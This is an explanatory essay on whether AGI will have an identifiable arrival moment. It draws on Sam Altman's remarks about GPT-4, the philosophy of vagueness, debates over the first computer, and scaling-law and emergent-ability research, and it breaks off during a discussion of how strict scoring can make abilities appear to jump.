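# GPT-4 as an early AI system, and whether AGI will have an identifiable moment

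## What Altman said about GPT-4 in 2023, and four things it can mean

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that replies to text with text. The American company OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023. Eleven days later the podcaster Lex Fridman published *Sam Altman* (2023), a conversation with OpenAI's chief executive. Altman made two claims that later evidence can test. He said people would look back on GPT-4 as "a very early AI". He also said progress in the field was "this continual exponential", so nobody could point to "the moment where AI went from not happening to happening", according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. Both claims bear on whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), in the broad sense of AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, will have an arrival date.

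### How OpenAI made GPT-4

GPT stands for "generative pre-trained transformer". A transformer is the kind of neural network behind most modern language models. GPT-1 appeared in 2018, GPT-2 in 2019, GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-3.5 in 2022. Each model's behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a simple chat window for using GPT-3.5. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, this release brought conversational AI into mainstream use.

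Most of the work of making such a model goes into pretraining. The network passes through a very large collection of text and at each point predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one. The training procedure then adjusts the parameters so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. Researchers track the result with a number called the loss. If the model gives the true next tokens of a text it has not seen the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, its loss is

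−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n.

A lower loss is better. A model has a loss of 0.69 if it gives every correct token a probability of one half, and 2.30 if that probability is one tenth.

Altman told Fridman that a freshly pretrained model can pass tests but is not easy to use. OpenAI therefore adds a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, receives a score for them, and shifts towards the outputs that score well. For ChatGPT, the scores came from human raters, who saw two answers and chose the better one. Altman thought this method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took remarkably little data.

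Developers use reinforcement learning differently for a reasoning model, training it to work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering so that it can spend more computation on hard questions than on easy ones. GPT-4 was not a reasoning model. When Fridman interviewed Altman again in March 2024, he observed that GPT spent roughly the same computation on every token, and Altman predicted "a new paradigm" for slower thinking (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). In August 2025, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* described GPT-5 as a fast model joined to a "deeper reasoning model" for harder problems.

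Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. Altman called such tests "evals" and thought they mattered less than how useful people found a model. Benchmark scores and usefulness can change at different rates. ChatGPT made a model far more useful to the public, although Altman said much of the underlying ability was there before. Progress could therefore look smooth on a benchmark and abrupt in use, or the reverse.

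### What he said, and what he did not

Altman first predicted that people would look back on GPT-4 as an early AI system. He said it was slow and buggy and did many things badly, but the earliest computers had been no better, and they had still pointed the way to something important that took a few decades to develop. He also conceded that these models were bad at counting words and characters. Someone had suggested to him that GPT-4 was the most complex software object humanity had yet produced. He thought that might be right, but also that making one would be trivial in a couple of decades.

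Fridman then asked which GPT a future Wikipedia page on the history of AI would single out. Altman left that to the historians. He said he would have a very hard time "pinpointing a single thing" because progress was a continual curve, but if he had to choose a moment he would "sort of pick ChatGPT". He chose it for "the usability of it", meaning the human feedback and the chat interface, and said the underlying model was not what had mattered. He was therefore naming a change in how people encountered the technology, and he identified no jump in the technology itself. His later choices vary. In a farewell message of May 2025, quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*, he credited GPT-4 with having "kicked off a revolution". That October, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he described GPT-3 as the "first moment" with a glimmer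 of human-like conversation.

When Altman said in 2023 that there was no moment, he was describing how AI had got going, not making a prediction about AGI. He said GPT-4 was "definitely not an AGI" and that a science-fiction novel presenting it as one would be a bad book. Elsewhere in the conversation he called it "a very, very larval proto-AGI thing", which is consistent with that view. He also described GPT-4 as "very early" rather than first, which leaves room for predecessors such as GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3.

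OpenAI did extend the idea of continuity to AGI in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a post from shortly before GPT-4's release: "The first AGI will be just a point along the continuum of intelligence." Here OpenAI denies that the first AGI will stand apart from the systems around it, but still assumes that there will be a first one.

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time: y = A·e^(kt), where A is the starting value and k sets the growth rate. Moving along the curve by a time s multiplies every value by e^(ks) and leaves the shape unchanged, so where the curve appears to bend depends on the scale of the axes. This is presumably why Altman connected exponential growth with the lack of an identifiable moment. But he never named the quantity that was growing. Computing power, revenue and the length of task a model can manage might each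 grow exponentially. A test score out of 100 cannot do so for long, and loss goes down as models improve.

Progress can also look different inside a laboratory than it does outside. Altman attributed the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4 to "hundreds of complicated things", small gains that multiply together into what he called "big leaps". Staff see these gains arrive one by one, while the public gets them in a single release. In March 2024 Fridman told Altman that the advances did feel like leaps from outside. Altman said progress felt "pretty continuous" to him, and wondered whether OpenAI should release its models in smaller steps. If smaller releases could make progress look smoother, then the jumps that users notice are weak evidence about the pace of the research.

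Altman gave his harshest assessment of GPT-4 in that second interview. "I think it kind of sucks," he said, and Morris (2024) used the line in the headline of *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*. He meant that it fell short of where the technology had to go. He still called the model amazing and used it as a brainstorming partner, but it could only occasionally complete a ten-step task on its own. He said people who had marvelled at GPT-3 now found it "unimaginably horrible", and he expected them to see GPT-4 the same way relatively soon. He also expected GPT-5 to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Smith (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming you?*, reported that when GPT-5 came out, Altman likened the three models to a high-school student, a college student and an expert. He was promoting the product when he made that comparison, which is not a measurement of the models' abilities.

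The retirement of GPT-4 is firmer evidence. OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* scheduled the model's shutdown in the company's developer interface for 23 October 2026, and by November OpenAI was also steering customers from GPT-5 to the GPT-6 series. GPT-4 is plainly an old model now, but whether it was an early one depends on how many more models follow it.

### What would count as AGI

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". The charter dates from April 2018, when The Next Web reported it in *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018), and it was still on OpenAI's site in 2026. But the new principles OpenAI issued in April 2026 put less weight on AGI, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

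The definition is demanding in some respects and vague in others. A system has to work with little supervision and do better than people, whereas the broader sense of AGI requires only that it match them. "Economically valuable work" includes plumbing and nursing as well as law and programming, unless one assumes an unstated exception. "Most" could mean most occupations, tasks, hours worked or wages paid, and AI might pass the halfway point for each in a different year.

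OpenAI has not kept to this wording either. *Planning for AGI and beyond* defines AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. In March 2024 Altman called the question of when AGI would arrive "very poorly formed" because people defined it so differently. He tentatively defined it as a system that can significantly increase the rate of scientific discovery. A system could do that without being able to run an office, or do most office work without discovering anything. Any date for AGI therefore depends on the definition used, and Altman himself said in the 2023 interview that specific definitions were starting to matter.

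### Four readings of "no identifiable moment"

Someone who says that AGI will have no identifiable moment may mean any of four things: that capability won't jump, that the word "AGI" has no sharp boundary, that people won't recognize AGI when it arrives, or that its arrival won't cause a shock in ordinary life. Any one of these claims could be true while the other three are false, so evidence for one need not support the rest.

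Altman's 2023 remark belongs with the claim that capability won't jump. Even if he is right that it climbs steadily, the arrival of AGI could still have a publicly known date and worldwide effects. Suppose governments have agreed on an exact test for AGI, a pass mark on a fixed list of a thousand work tasks, and scores rise by half a point a month. Eventually a system passes, though it is barely better than the one that failed the month before. The examiners announce the result the same day, and within weeks employers who had been waiting for the certificate cut their office staff by half.

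Whether the word "AGI" has a sharp boundary is a separate question. Altman cast doubt on this in March 2024, when he described AGI as a mile marker that "we fuzzily cross". But a vague word can have a clear first case if progress skips the borderline ones. Suppose a laboratory goes, in a single release, from a model that could hold down no job to one that could hold down nearly all of them. No system would ever be a borderline case, so people would recognise the new model as AGI that day without having to settle where the boundary lay, and their working lives would change at once.

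Fridman raised the problem of recognition. When Altman asked him whether GPT-4 was an AGI, he answered that if it was, "we wouldn't know immediately", because a model might have abilities that nobody had yet learned to use. For example, a developer might release a model that is far better than its predecessor and would pass an exact test for AGI, but never give it the test because it behaves much like the old model when given ordinary instructions. Customers would gradually discover how to get more out of it. Firms would cut enough staff to affect whole towns, and newspapers would attribute the job losses to interest rates. Some years later, a researcher could run the test on a stored copy and date AGI to the original release. A milder version of this delay occurred with GPT-4. By Altman's account, OpenAI finished training it in the summer of 2022 and spent the following months on safety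 testing and alignment. When ChatGPT astonished the public that November, a stronger model already existed, and almost nobody outside the company could have known.

In 2023 Altman told an anecdote about how little shock people felt. Over the weekend after the release, someone had said to him, "you shipped an AGI", and had added that they were going about their daily life and were not that impressed. Altman did not accept that he had shipped an AGI, but he agreed that the world was "continuing on". Suppose that a model passes an agreed test by a wide margin, and that its developer announces the result the same day. If an hour of the model's work costs more than an hour of a human expert's, and only a few laboratories have access, the date will be public knowledge but people will still go to work as usual. Chess offers a small precedent, since IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion,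 Garry Kasparov, on a known date in 1997, and Altman observed that the game had since become more popular than ever.

His later remarks complicate this last reading. In March 2024 he asked Fridman whether the global economy felt any different than before GPT-4's launch, answered "no" himself, and explained that for him AGI implied a major change in the world. If AGI is defined that way, it cannot arrive and leave ordinary life unchanged, though it could if the definition concerns only what a system can do.

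## Whether gradual progress can have a first moment

Altman said that nobody could point to the moment when AI began because progress was a continual exponential. If that reason is good, it should apply to AGI too. How good it is depends on what kind of moment one means.

### Exponential curves have no bend of their own

Suppose that some measure of AI ability starts at 1 and doubles every year, though whether any real measure does is an empirical question. The measure would reach 1,024 after ten years and 1,048,576 after twenty. On a graph of the first ten years, with a linear vertical axis that ends at 1,024, the line stays near the bottom until about year 7, when it is an eighth of the way up. It then rises steeply, and most people would say that the curve bends there. On a graph of all twenty years, the value at year 7 is about 0.01% of the full height, too small to see. The line doesn't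 get an eighth of the way up until year 17, so the bend appears ten years later even though the quantity is the same.

The bend moves because waiting only multiplies an exponential by a constant, as e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) · e^(kt) shows. In the example, any ten-year wait multiplies the quantity by 1,024, so the graph of years 10 to 20 has the same shape as the graph of years 0 to 10, with larger numbers on the vertical axis. On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiplications, the curve becomes a straight line with no bend.

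Steepness gives no better landmark, because any date based on it depends on the unit of measurement. The quantity here begins to grow by more than one unit a year after about six months, or after ten and a half years if it is counted in thousands.

People living through such growth may well believe repeatedly that they have just reached the turning point. Each year the quantity gains more than it gained in all the earlier years combined. An observer in year 5 can see this and conclude that growth has just taken off, and an observer in year 15, looking at a graph of the same shape, can conclude the same. Altman was right at least that the shape of an exponential doesn't single out a date.

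### A fixed line still has a date

The usual definitions of AGI set a threshold by comparing machines with people, so the threshold does not depend on the shape of the progress curve. By the intermediate value theorem, a quantity that rises continuously from below a threshold to above it must equal the threshold at some time. If the quantity never stops rising, this happens exactly once. For example, a child grows without jumps but still passes 150 centimetres on a particular day, and the doubling quantity passes 100 after log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 years.

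Measurement error makes the date uncertain by roughly the size of the error divided by the speed of the rise. If a score climbs half a point a month and the test is accurate to within two points, the crossing could lie up to four months on either side of the best estimate. Disagreement about where to draw the line also makes the date uncertain, but less so when exponential growth is faster. Suppose one person sets the bar ten times higher than another. If the quantity doubles every year, their dates are 3.3 years apart, but if it doubles every three months, they are only ten months apart.

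Laboratories release models one at a time, and each model is either above or below a given threshold, so the first one above it has a name and a release date. Smooth progress does rule out a large difference between that model and the one before it.

### Several abilities give several dates

The argument so far depends on there being one thing to measure, which some AI researchers deny. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out their objection. A system may write software like an expert but fail at basic physical reasoning, a pattern that Dell'Acqua and colleagues named a "jagged technological frontier" in 2023. If abilities stay that uneven, there is no single dimension to track and no agreed way to combine the separate dimensions.

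In an invented example of how this affects dates, a system is scored on three abilities: writing software, running a long project, and learning an unfamiliar job from colleagues. A score of 100 on each is the level of a skilled professional. The software score starts at 60 and rises 20 points a year, the project score starts at 40 and rises 10, and the learning score starts at 20 and rises 8. Two economists agree to call the system AGI when its weighted average reaches 100. One weights software at 60 per cent, projects at 30 and learning at 10, while the other weights them at 20, 30 and 50.

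| Year | Software | Long projects | Learning a new job | First economist's average | Second economist's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 20 | 50.0 | 34 |
| 2 | 100 | 60 | 36 | 81.6 | 56 |
| 4 | 140 | 80 | 52 | 113.2 | 78 |
| 6 | 180 | 100 | 68 | 144.8 | 100 |
| 8 | 220 | 120 | 84 | 176.4 | 122 |
| 10 | 260 | 140 | 100 | 208.0 | 144 |

The first economist dates AGI to three years and two months, and the second dates it to six years. Someone who requires professional level in every ability would date it to ten years. All three abilities rise in straight lines, so neither jumps nor their absence cause the disagreement. Each economist can still identify a moment, because each average crosses 100 on a single date.

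The date a formula gives can depend on how it treats scores above 100. On the first economist's date, the system scores about 123 for software, 72 for projects and 45 for learning. It programs extremely well but can't be trained for a new job, and it passes only because its extra points in software make up for the missing points in the other two abilities. If the economists stopped counting points above 100, the average could reach 100 only when all three abilities had done so. Both economists would then name year 10, whatever weights they used.

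However the abilities are weighted, the date must fall between year 2, when the first ability reaches 100, and year 10, when the last one does. If all three reached professional level in the same month, everyone would name that month. The objection about jaggedness therefore depends on a forecast that the weak abilities will keep lagging far behind the strong ones.

Choosing 100 as the line also means deciding whose ability it represents. People differ in schooling, culture and the tools they can use, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out, and there is no standard list of tasks or fixed budget of time and resources for comparing a person with a machine. The line could represent a typical adult or the best specialist in each field, and AI may reach those two levels years apart.

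*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) cites expert surveys with a median date of 2047 for machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates now look late, but the 69-year gap between two descriptions that sound nearly alike suggests that the respondents' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded.

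The same paper describes the 2023 dispute, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4. Critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. The paper likens AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, which are terms of praise with many parts that rival groups use in their own favour while knowing that others dispute them. All this supports "no identifiable moment" in the sense that the word "AGI" has no clear boundary, but uneven abilities are not evidence that capability rises without jumps.

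### Heaps and borderline cases

Suppose the rivals settle their dispute by agreeing that AGI means being able to do the great majority of a fixed list of a thousand tasks, but nobody sets a pass mark. "AGI" is still vague, meaning that it has borderline cases, and vague words give rise to an old puzzle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces it to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, two do not, and if two do not, three do not. A million such steps lead to the conclusion that a million grains do not make a heap.

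The version for AGI runs as follows:

1. A system that can do none of the thousand tasks is not AGI.
2. If a system that can do n tasks is not AGI, a system that can do n + 1 is not AGI either.
3. So a system that can do all thousand is not AGI.

The argument "smooth progress, so no moment" sounds convincing because of its second premise, that one more task cannot turn an ordinary program into AGI. If that is true, there is no step at which AGI arrives. But the same premise also implies that AGI never arrives, even when a system can do everything on the list. By similar reasoning, if we start with an AGI that can do everything and remove one task at a time, a system that can do nothing would still be AGI. Anyone who thinks that AGI is possible and that pocket calculators are not AGI has to give up the premise, though philosophers disagree about how to do so.

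One answer is supervaluationism. Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, proposed that a vague sentence is true if it is true on every acceptable way of making its words precise, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither. Suppose competent speakers could reasonably put the pass mark for AGI anywhere from 700 to 950 tasks. Then a system that can do 650 is not AGI, one that can do 960 is, and the question has no answer for one that can do 800. If the best system gains ten tasks a month, "AGI has arrived" is neither true nor false for about two years.

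On this view, it is still true that some month is the first month of AGI, because every acceptable pass mark gives one. But different pass marks give different months, so it is not true of any particular month that AGI began then. Supervaluationists say AGI would have a sharp boundary only if that were true of a particular month.

Fine's theory also preserves logical connections between borderline statements. He imagined a blob on the border between pink and red. "It is pink" and "it is red" are each indefinite, but "it is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words makes both apply. Similarly, "the March model was the first AGI" and "the May model was the first AGI" may each be indefinite, but the claim that both were first is false. The theory also makes it true that if the March model was AGI, then a May model that can do more of the tasks is AGI as well. A historian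 who accepts Fine's view can therefore say in which period AGI arrived and put the models in order without naming the first.

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry notes an odd consequence of the theory. It makes it true that some step makes the difference, even though there is no step of which this is true. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe accepts this oddity because she thinks the theory does better than its rivals overall. The ends of the range are also a problem. If speakers can reasonably set the pass mark at 950, it is hard to see why 951 would be unreasonable. The transition period then has no sharp beginning or end, so "AGI arrived between these two dates" raises the original problem for each date.

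The British philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that borderline questions have answers. In *Vagueness*, Williamson (1994) argues that removing one particular grain turns a heap into something else, and that people cannot know which grain it is. In a popular essay, Williamson (2016) wrote that there is a stage at which the heap stops being one, but "you have no way of recognising that stage when it arrives". On this view, one system will be the first AGI and there will be a correct date for its arrival, but nobody will ever be able to establish that date, even with complete records.

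Part of Williamson's explanation is that how people use a word fixes its boundary. Nobody can survey all that use or work out how it determines the boundary. Usage also changes, and the boundary may move with it. A system that counted as AGI under the term's 2020 usage might not count under its 2030 usage.

He adds a principle about inexact knowledge. If someone knows that a system is AGI, and isn't just guessing correctly, then a very slightly weaker system must be AGI too. Otherwise the judgement was so nearly wrong that it was right only by luck. On a gradual path, the system one step before the first AGI is by definition not AGI, so nobody can know that the first one is. Any system that people know to be AGI therefore has a predecessor that was already AGI. The argument assumes that each step is small, so a laboratory that skipped all the borderline cases in one release could know what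 it had built.

Many philosophers find hidden boundaries hard to believe in. Wright (1995), in *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness*, asked defenders of such boundaries to make it credible that exact cut-offs exist and to explain why nobody can find them. Williamson's principle about inexact knowledge addresses the second task better than the first. He defends the existence of cut-offs mostly by arguing that standard logic, in which every statement is either true or false, is simple, powerful and well tested, and that the alternatives do worse.

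Probably the most tempting alternative for AI treats truth as a matter of degree, so that it might be one-fifth true that GPT-4 is AGI and half true that a successor is. Williamson objected to the usual version of this theory using two heaps that match grain for grain. The same objection applies to exact copies of one AI model running in two buildings. If it is half true that each copy is AGI, the usual rules make it half true that the first copy is AGI and the second is not. But that statement should be rejected outright, because the copies are identical. Dorothy Edgington's theory of degrees avoids the problem by not calculating the truth of a compound statement from the truth of its parts.

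Fine and Williamson disagree about whether there is a hidden fact about when AGI first arrives, but on both views, if progress is gradual, no one could name the first AGI in the ordinary sense of the word. Both allow that people can later know with complete confidence that AGI exists. Both also allow people to stipulate a boundary. Williamson's essay mentions a council that fines people for dumping a "heap" of sand in public. Such a council would be sensible to specify a weight in the rule, and parties to a contract that mentions AGI can likewise specify a pass mark. Fine would say that they had filled a gap in the word's meaning, while Williamson would presumably say that they had introduced a new, more exact word, almost certainly with a different boundary from the old one.

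### What witnesses cannot know

A separate difficulty is that an event may be identifiable as a beginning only later. In "Narrative Sentences" (1962), the American philosopher Arthur Danto asked whether a perfect record of events, made as they happened, would give historians everything they want. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows and records everything as it happens. In 1618 the Chronicler can record that men threw officials from a window in Prague, but not that the Thirty Years War has begun, because that description depends on events up to 1648.

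Danto called such descriptions narrative sentences. According to the definition Haddock quotes in *Danto's Dialectic*, they refer to at least two events at different times but describe only the earlier one. The later event has to happen for the sentence to be true, so watching the earlier one more closely cannot show whether it is true.

"The first of its lineage" is a description of this kind, because a lineage needs descendants. Northcott (2026), in *What did Danto show?*, takes an example from Daniel Dennett. When a population splits in two, nobody can tell at the time whether a new species has begun, because that depends on what happens to the two groups over many generations. Dennett described biologists as "retrospectively crowning" the split once they know its results. Altman's remark about GPT-4 also depends on later events, because calling a system "a very early AI" describes it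 by its successors, and in March 2023 the important ones did not exist. He correctly phrased the remark as a prediction about what people would say when they looked back.

"The first system to do 900 of the thousand tasks" is different because its truth depends on that system's score and the scores of earlier systems, which an Ideal Chronicler would have on the day. Danto's argument therefore does not apply to definitions of AGI that refer only to what a system can do. It does apply to descriptions such as "the model that began the age of AGI", and to any definition that includes effects on the world. It applies to Altman's later view that AGI implies a major change in the world, because a witness would have to wait for the change before knowing that a given release was AGI.

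Northcott distinguishes two reasons why contemporaries may miss what an event was. The relevant facts may not exist yet, as in the case of the Thirty Years War, or people may lack the concept they need to recognize them. Charles Darwin spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley in 1831 and noticed none of the scored rocks and perched boulders that a glacier had left there. Astronomers took photographs that included black holes before anyone had the idea of a black hole. Researchers may likewise come to classify AI systems by a property that nobody has a word for yet, and find that the first system to have it attracted little attention.

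Northcott is unimpressed by the wider claims that philosophers have built on Danto. He argues that the same limits affect the sciences as well as history, and that they matter little in practice. Everyone already knows that some explanations have to wait. The difference between his two reasons may have one practical consequence for AI. No record made today can contain the future, but astronomers could find the black holes because somebody had kept the old photographs. A laboratory that keeps its old models gives later researchers the same chance.

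### Which machine was the first computer

Altman himself compared GPT-4 to the earliest computers, and historians have argued for decades over which of those came first. Five machines are the usual candidates. Konrad Zuse built the Z3 in Berlin out of relays, which are electrically operated switches. At Iowa State College, John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry used electronic valves in a machine that only solved systems of linear equations. Colossus helped British codebreakers at Bletchley Park attack German ciphers. J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly built ENIAC for the US Army at the University of Pennsylvania. The Manchester Baby was a small experimental machine that held its program in the same electronic memory as its data.

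| Machine | Year | Electronic | Programmable | General-purpose | Program in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 1941 | No | Yes | Disputed | No |
| Atanasoff–Berry Computer | 1942 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Colossus | 1944 | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| ENIAC | 1945 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not at first |
| Manchester Baby | 1948 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first computer in the table is the Z3 if a computer must be programmable, and the Atanasoff–Berry Computer if it must be electronic. It is Colossus if a computer must be electronic and at least partly programmable, and ENIAC if it must also be general-purpose. The Computer History Museum's *The Neverending Quest for “Firsts”* quotes the historian Mike Williams as saying that "anything can be a first if you put enough adjectives before the noun".

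Writers also disagree about whether adjectives such as "Turing-complete" apply to particular machines. A machine is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it could carry out any calculation that any computer can. Scaruffi's *Intelligence is not Artificial* lists the Z3 as Turing-complete. The blogger lcamtuf writes in *There were no ancient computers and it's fine* that it was not, in the conventional sense, and considers the test a poor one anyway. ENIAC was the first computer by that test, but lcamtuf regards the Z3 as unmistakably a real computer because it carried out complex plans that its users specified.

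The term "stored program" has caused a similar dispute. Copeland and Proudfoot, in *Alan Turing*, say that neither Colossus nor ENIAC kept programs in memory, and that people had to move cables and set switches by hand to give either machine a new task. But ENIAC's operators converted it in 1948, and the historian Thomas Haigh and his collaborators argue that it then became the first computer to run a program stored in memory, ahead of the Baby. Whether they are right depends partly on whether memory that the machine could read but not alter counts. The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook's *What is a Computer?* goes further than Copeland and Proudfoot and denies that ENIAC or Colossus was a computer in the modern sense.

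A court once ruled on who first invented the electronic computer. In 1967, Honeywell, an American manufacturer, sued Sperry Rand to overturn the ENIAC patent, which a Sperry Rand subsidiary was trying to enforce. On 19 October 1973, in *Honeywell Inc. v. Sperry Rand Corp.*, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota held the patent invalid. Judge Earl Larson found that Eckert and Mauchly "did not themselves first invent the automatic electronic computer" but derived it from Atanasoff (quoted in the IEEE Computer Society's *Earl R. Larson*).

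The ruling settled who could collect royalties but not which computer came first, because the court was applying the precise tests of patent law. Under those tests, a single public use of a machine more than a year before the patent application is enough to make the patent invalid. The machine that came first under Larson's description, "automatic electronic computer", could not be programmed. Britain had also kept Colossus secret, and the public didn't learn what it was until later in the 1970s, so for some thirty years almost nobody could have proposed it as the first computer.

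The meaning of "computer" changed while the early machines were being built. A computer had been a person who did calculations for a living. The phrase "computing machine" gave way to "computer" only in the late 1940s and early 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing*. In 1941, Zuse could not have announced the first computer in today's sense, because that sense was based partly on the stored-program machines that came after his.

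Altman's comparison holds up well for how the word is used. People agree that computers arrived in the 1940s, most don't need a more exact date, and the lack of an agreed first machine has not harmed the field. The same could easily happen with AGI.

The comparison with early computers is much weaker as support for his claim about smooth progress. Separate teams built the five machines from different parts for different jobs, some without knowing of the others, so the machines were not successive points on a curve. Historians disagree about which came first because the features of a modern computer appeared in different combinations, much as the two economists disagree because the abilities mature at different times. Once historians specify the kind of computer they mean, they can often date the first one very precisely. The Manchester Baby, for example, ran its first program on 21 June 1948.

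GPT-4 belongs to a numbered series from one company, with public release dates. Even if people come to remember the models of its time as they remember ENIAC, they will find those models far easier to put in order than early computers. They will also need the laboratories' internal records to date the models exactly, since a finished model can exist for months before its release, as GPT-4 did.

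## Scaling experiments: smooth loss and abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers study whether capability rises without jumps by running scaling experiments, in which they train a series of models by the same method, from small to large, and measure how the results change with size. OpenAI ran one to forecast GPT-4's performance.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

A training run as large as GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to know roughly how it would turn out. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes, the company trained much smaller models by the same method and fitted a formula to their losses:

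L(C) = aC^b + c

C is compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. Every tenfold increase in compute shrinks it by the same factor, which makes each absolute gain smaller than the last. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. Researchers call this kind of fitted formula a scaling law.

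The runs used to fit the curve each used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its prediction shortly after the large run started, without looking at partial results, and measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data. The final loss fell almost exactly on the curve. OpenAI published the result as a graph without giving a number for the error, and it didn't disclose GPT-4's size or compute, so outsiders can't redo the calculation. Still, predicting loss across a ten-thousandfold increase in compute is a demanding test, and the prediction's accuracy is good evidence that loss didn't jump on the way to GPT-4.

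The most widely used scaling law treats the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D separately:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a fixed budget has to split it between a larger model and more text. With the best split, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). If α and β were both 0.3, the exponent would be −0.15, and ten thousand times more compute would cut that part of the loss to a quarter.

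The smooth curve appears only if researchers tune each model well. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) estimated scaling laws from models with 4 million to 34 million parameters, varying settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. They found no reliable law when they tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each scale, a rough one with 64, and an accurate one with 256. Larger models were less sensitive to the settings. A scaling law therefore describes the best a method can do at each size, and if the models are poorly tuned, their performance could jump between sizes for reasons unrelated to scale.

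OpenAI also tried to forecast something closer to a useful skill. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems, and a model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its attempts that produce a working program. OpenAI fitted

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

to runs that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and registered its predictions before training ended. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The others did almost as well, except that GPT-4 scored lower than predicted on the easiest group.

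The formula uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so OpenAI needed problems that every small model in the fit could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. The result showed that a weak ability grew predictably into a stronger one, but because OpenAI left out the hardest problems, it could not show whether an ability that small models lack altogether would appear in a large one.

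OpenAI wrote that some capabilities "remain hard to predict" and gave an example from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one task, Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise from the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had been falling as models grew. Extending that trend would have predicted a further drop for GPT-4, but its accuracy rose.

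### Abilities that appeared only in large models

Nine months before GPT-4's release, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of cases that scaling laws would not have predicted. It defined an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. On a graph, performance stays close to random guessing up to some scale, then rises well above chance.

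"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" gives arithmetic with three-digit numbers as one example. GPT-3 models scored close to zero as training compute increased by several powers of ten, until scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² operations, in the 13-billion-parameter version. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose at about 10²³ operations, with 68 billion parameters. Another example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing on average, while the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 did much better.

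A third task, Word in Context, shows how such results can mislead people. The task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest version of GPT-3 failed, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. More scale turned out to be enough. PaLM, a later Google model of the same general type, scored above chance with 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations.

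These graphs plot compute on a logarithmic axis, so a rise that looks sudden can span a large increase in compute. PaLM's two largest versions differed about tenfold in compute, with no model in between to show the shape of the rise. If compute for the largest training runs grew fourfold a year, a tenfold increase would take about 20 months. An ability that looks instantaneous on the graph could then have improved over that period, if anyone had trained the models in between. Wei and colleagues also warned that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, because better data or training can lower it.

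Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out intermediate steps, beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems only in models with about 100 billion parameters. A model of that size may have the ability for some time before anybody thinks of the prompt that brings it out, so people may not recognise a new ability when it first appears.

### How a strict score can create a jump

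*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. The paper assumes that loss falls smoothly as models get larger. The probability of getting a single token right, p = e^(−loss), then rises smoothly too. But arithmetic tests usually give credit only if the whole answer is right. If the answer has n tokens and the errors are independent, the chance of full credit is pⁿ.

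For an answer of ten tokens, the numbers are as follows.

| Chance of getting one token right (p) | Chance of getting all ten right (p¹⁰) | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3.0 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.98 | 0.82 | 0.2 |

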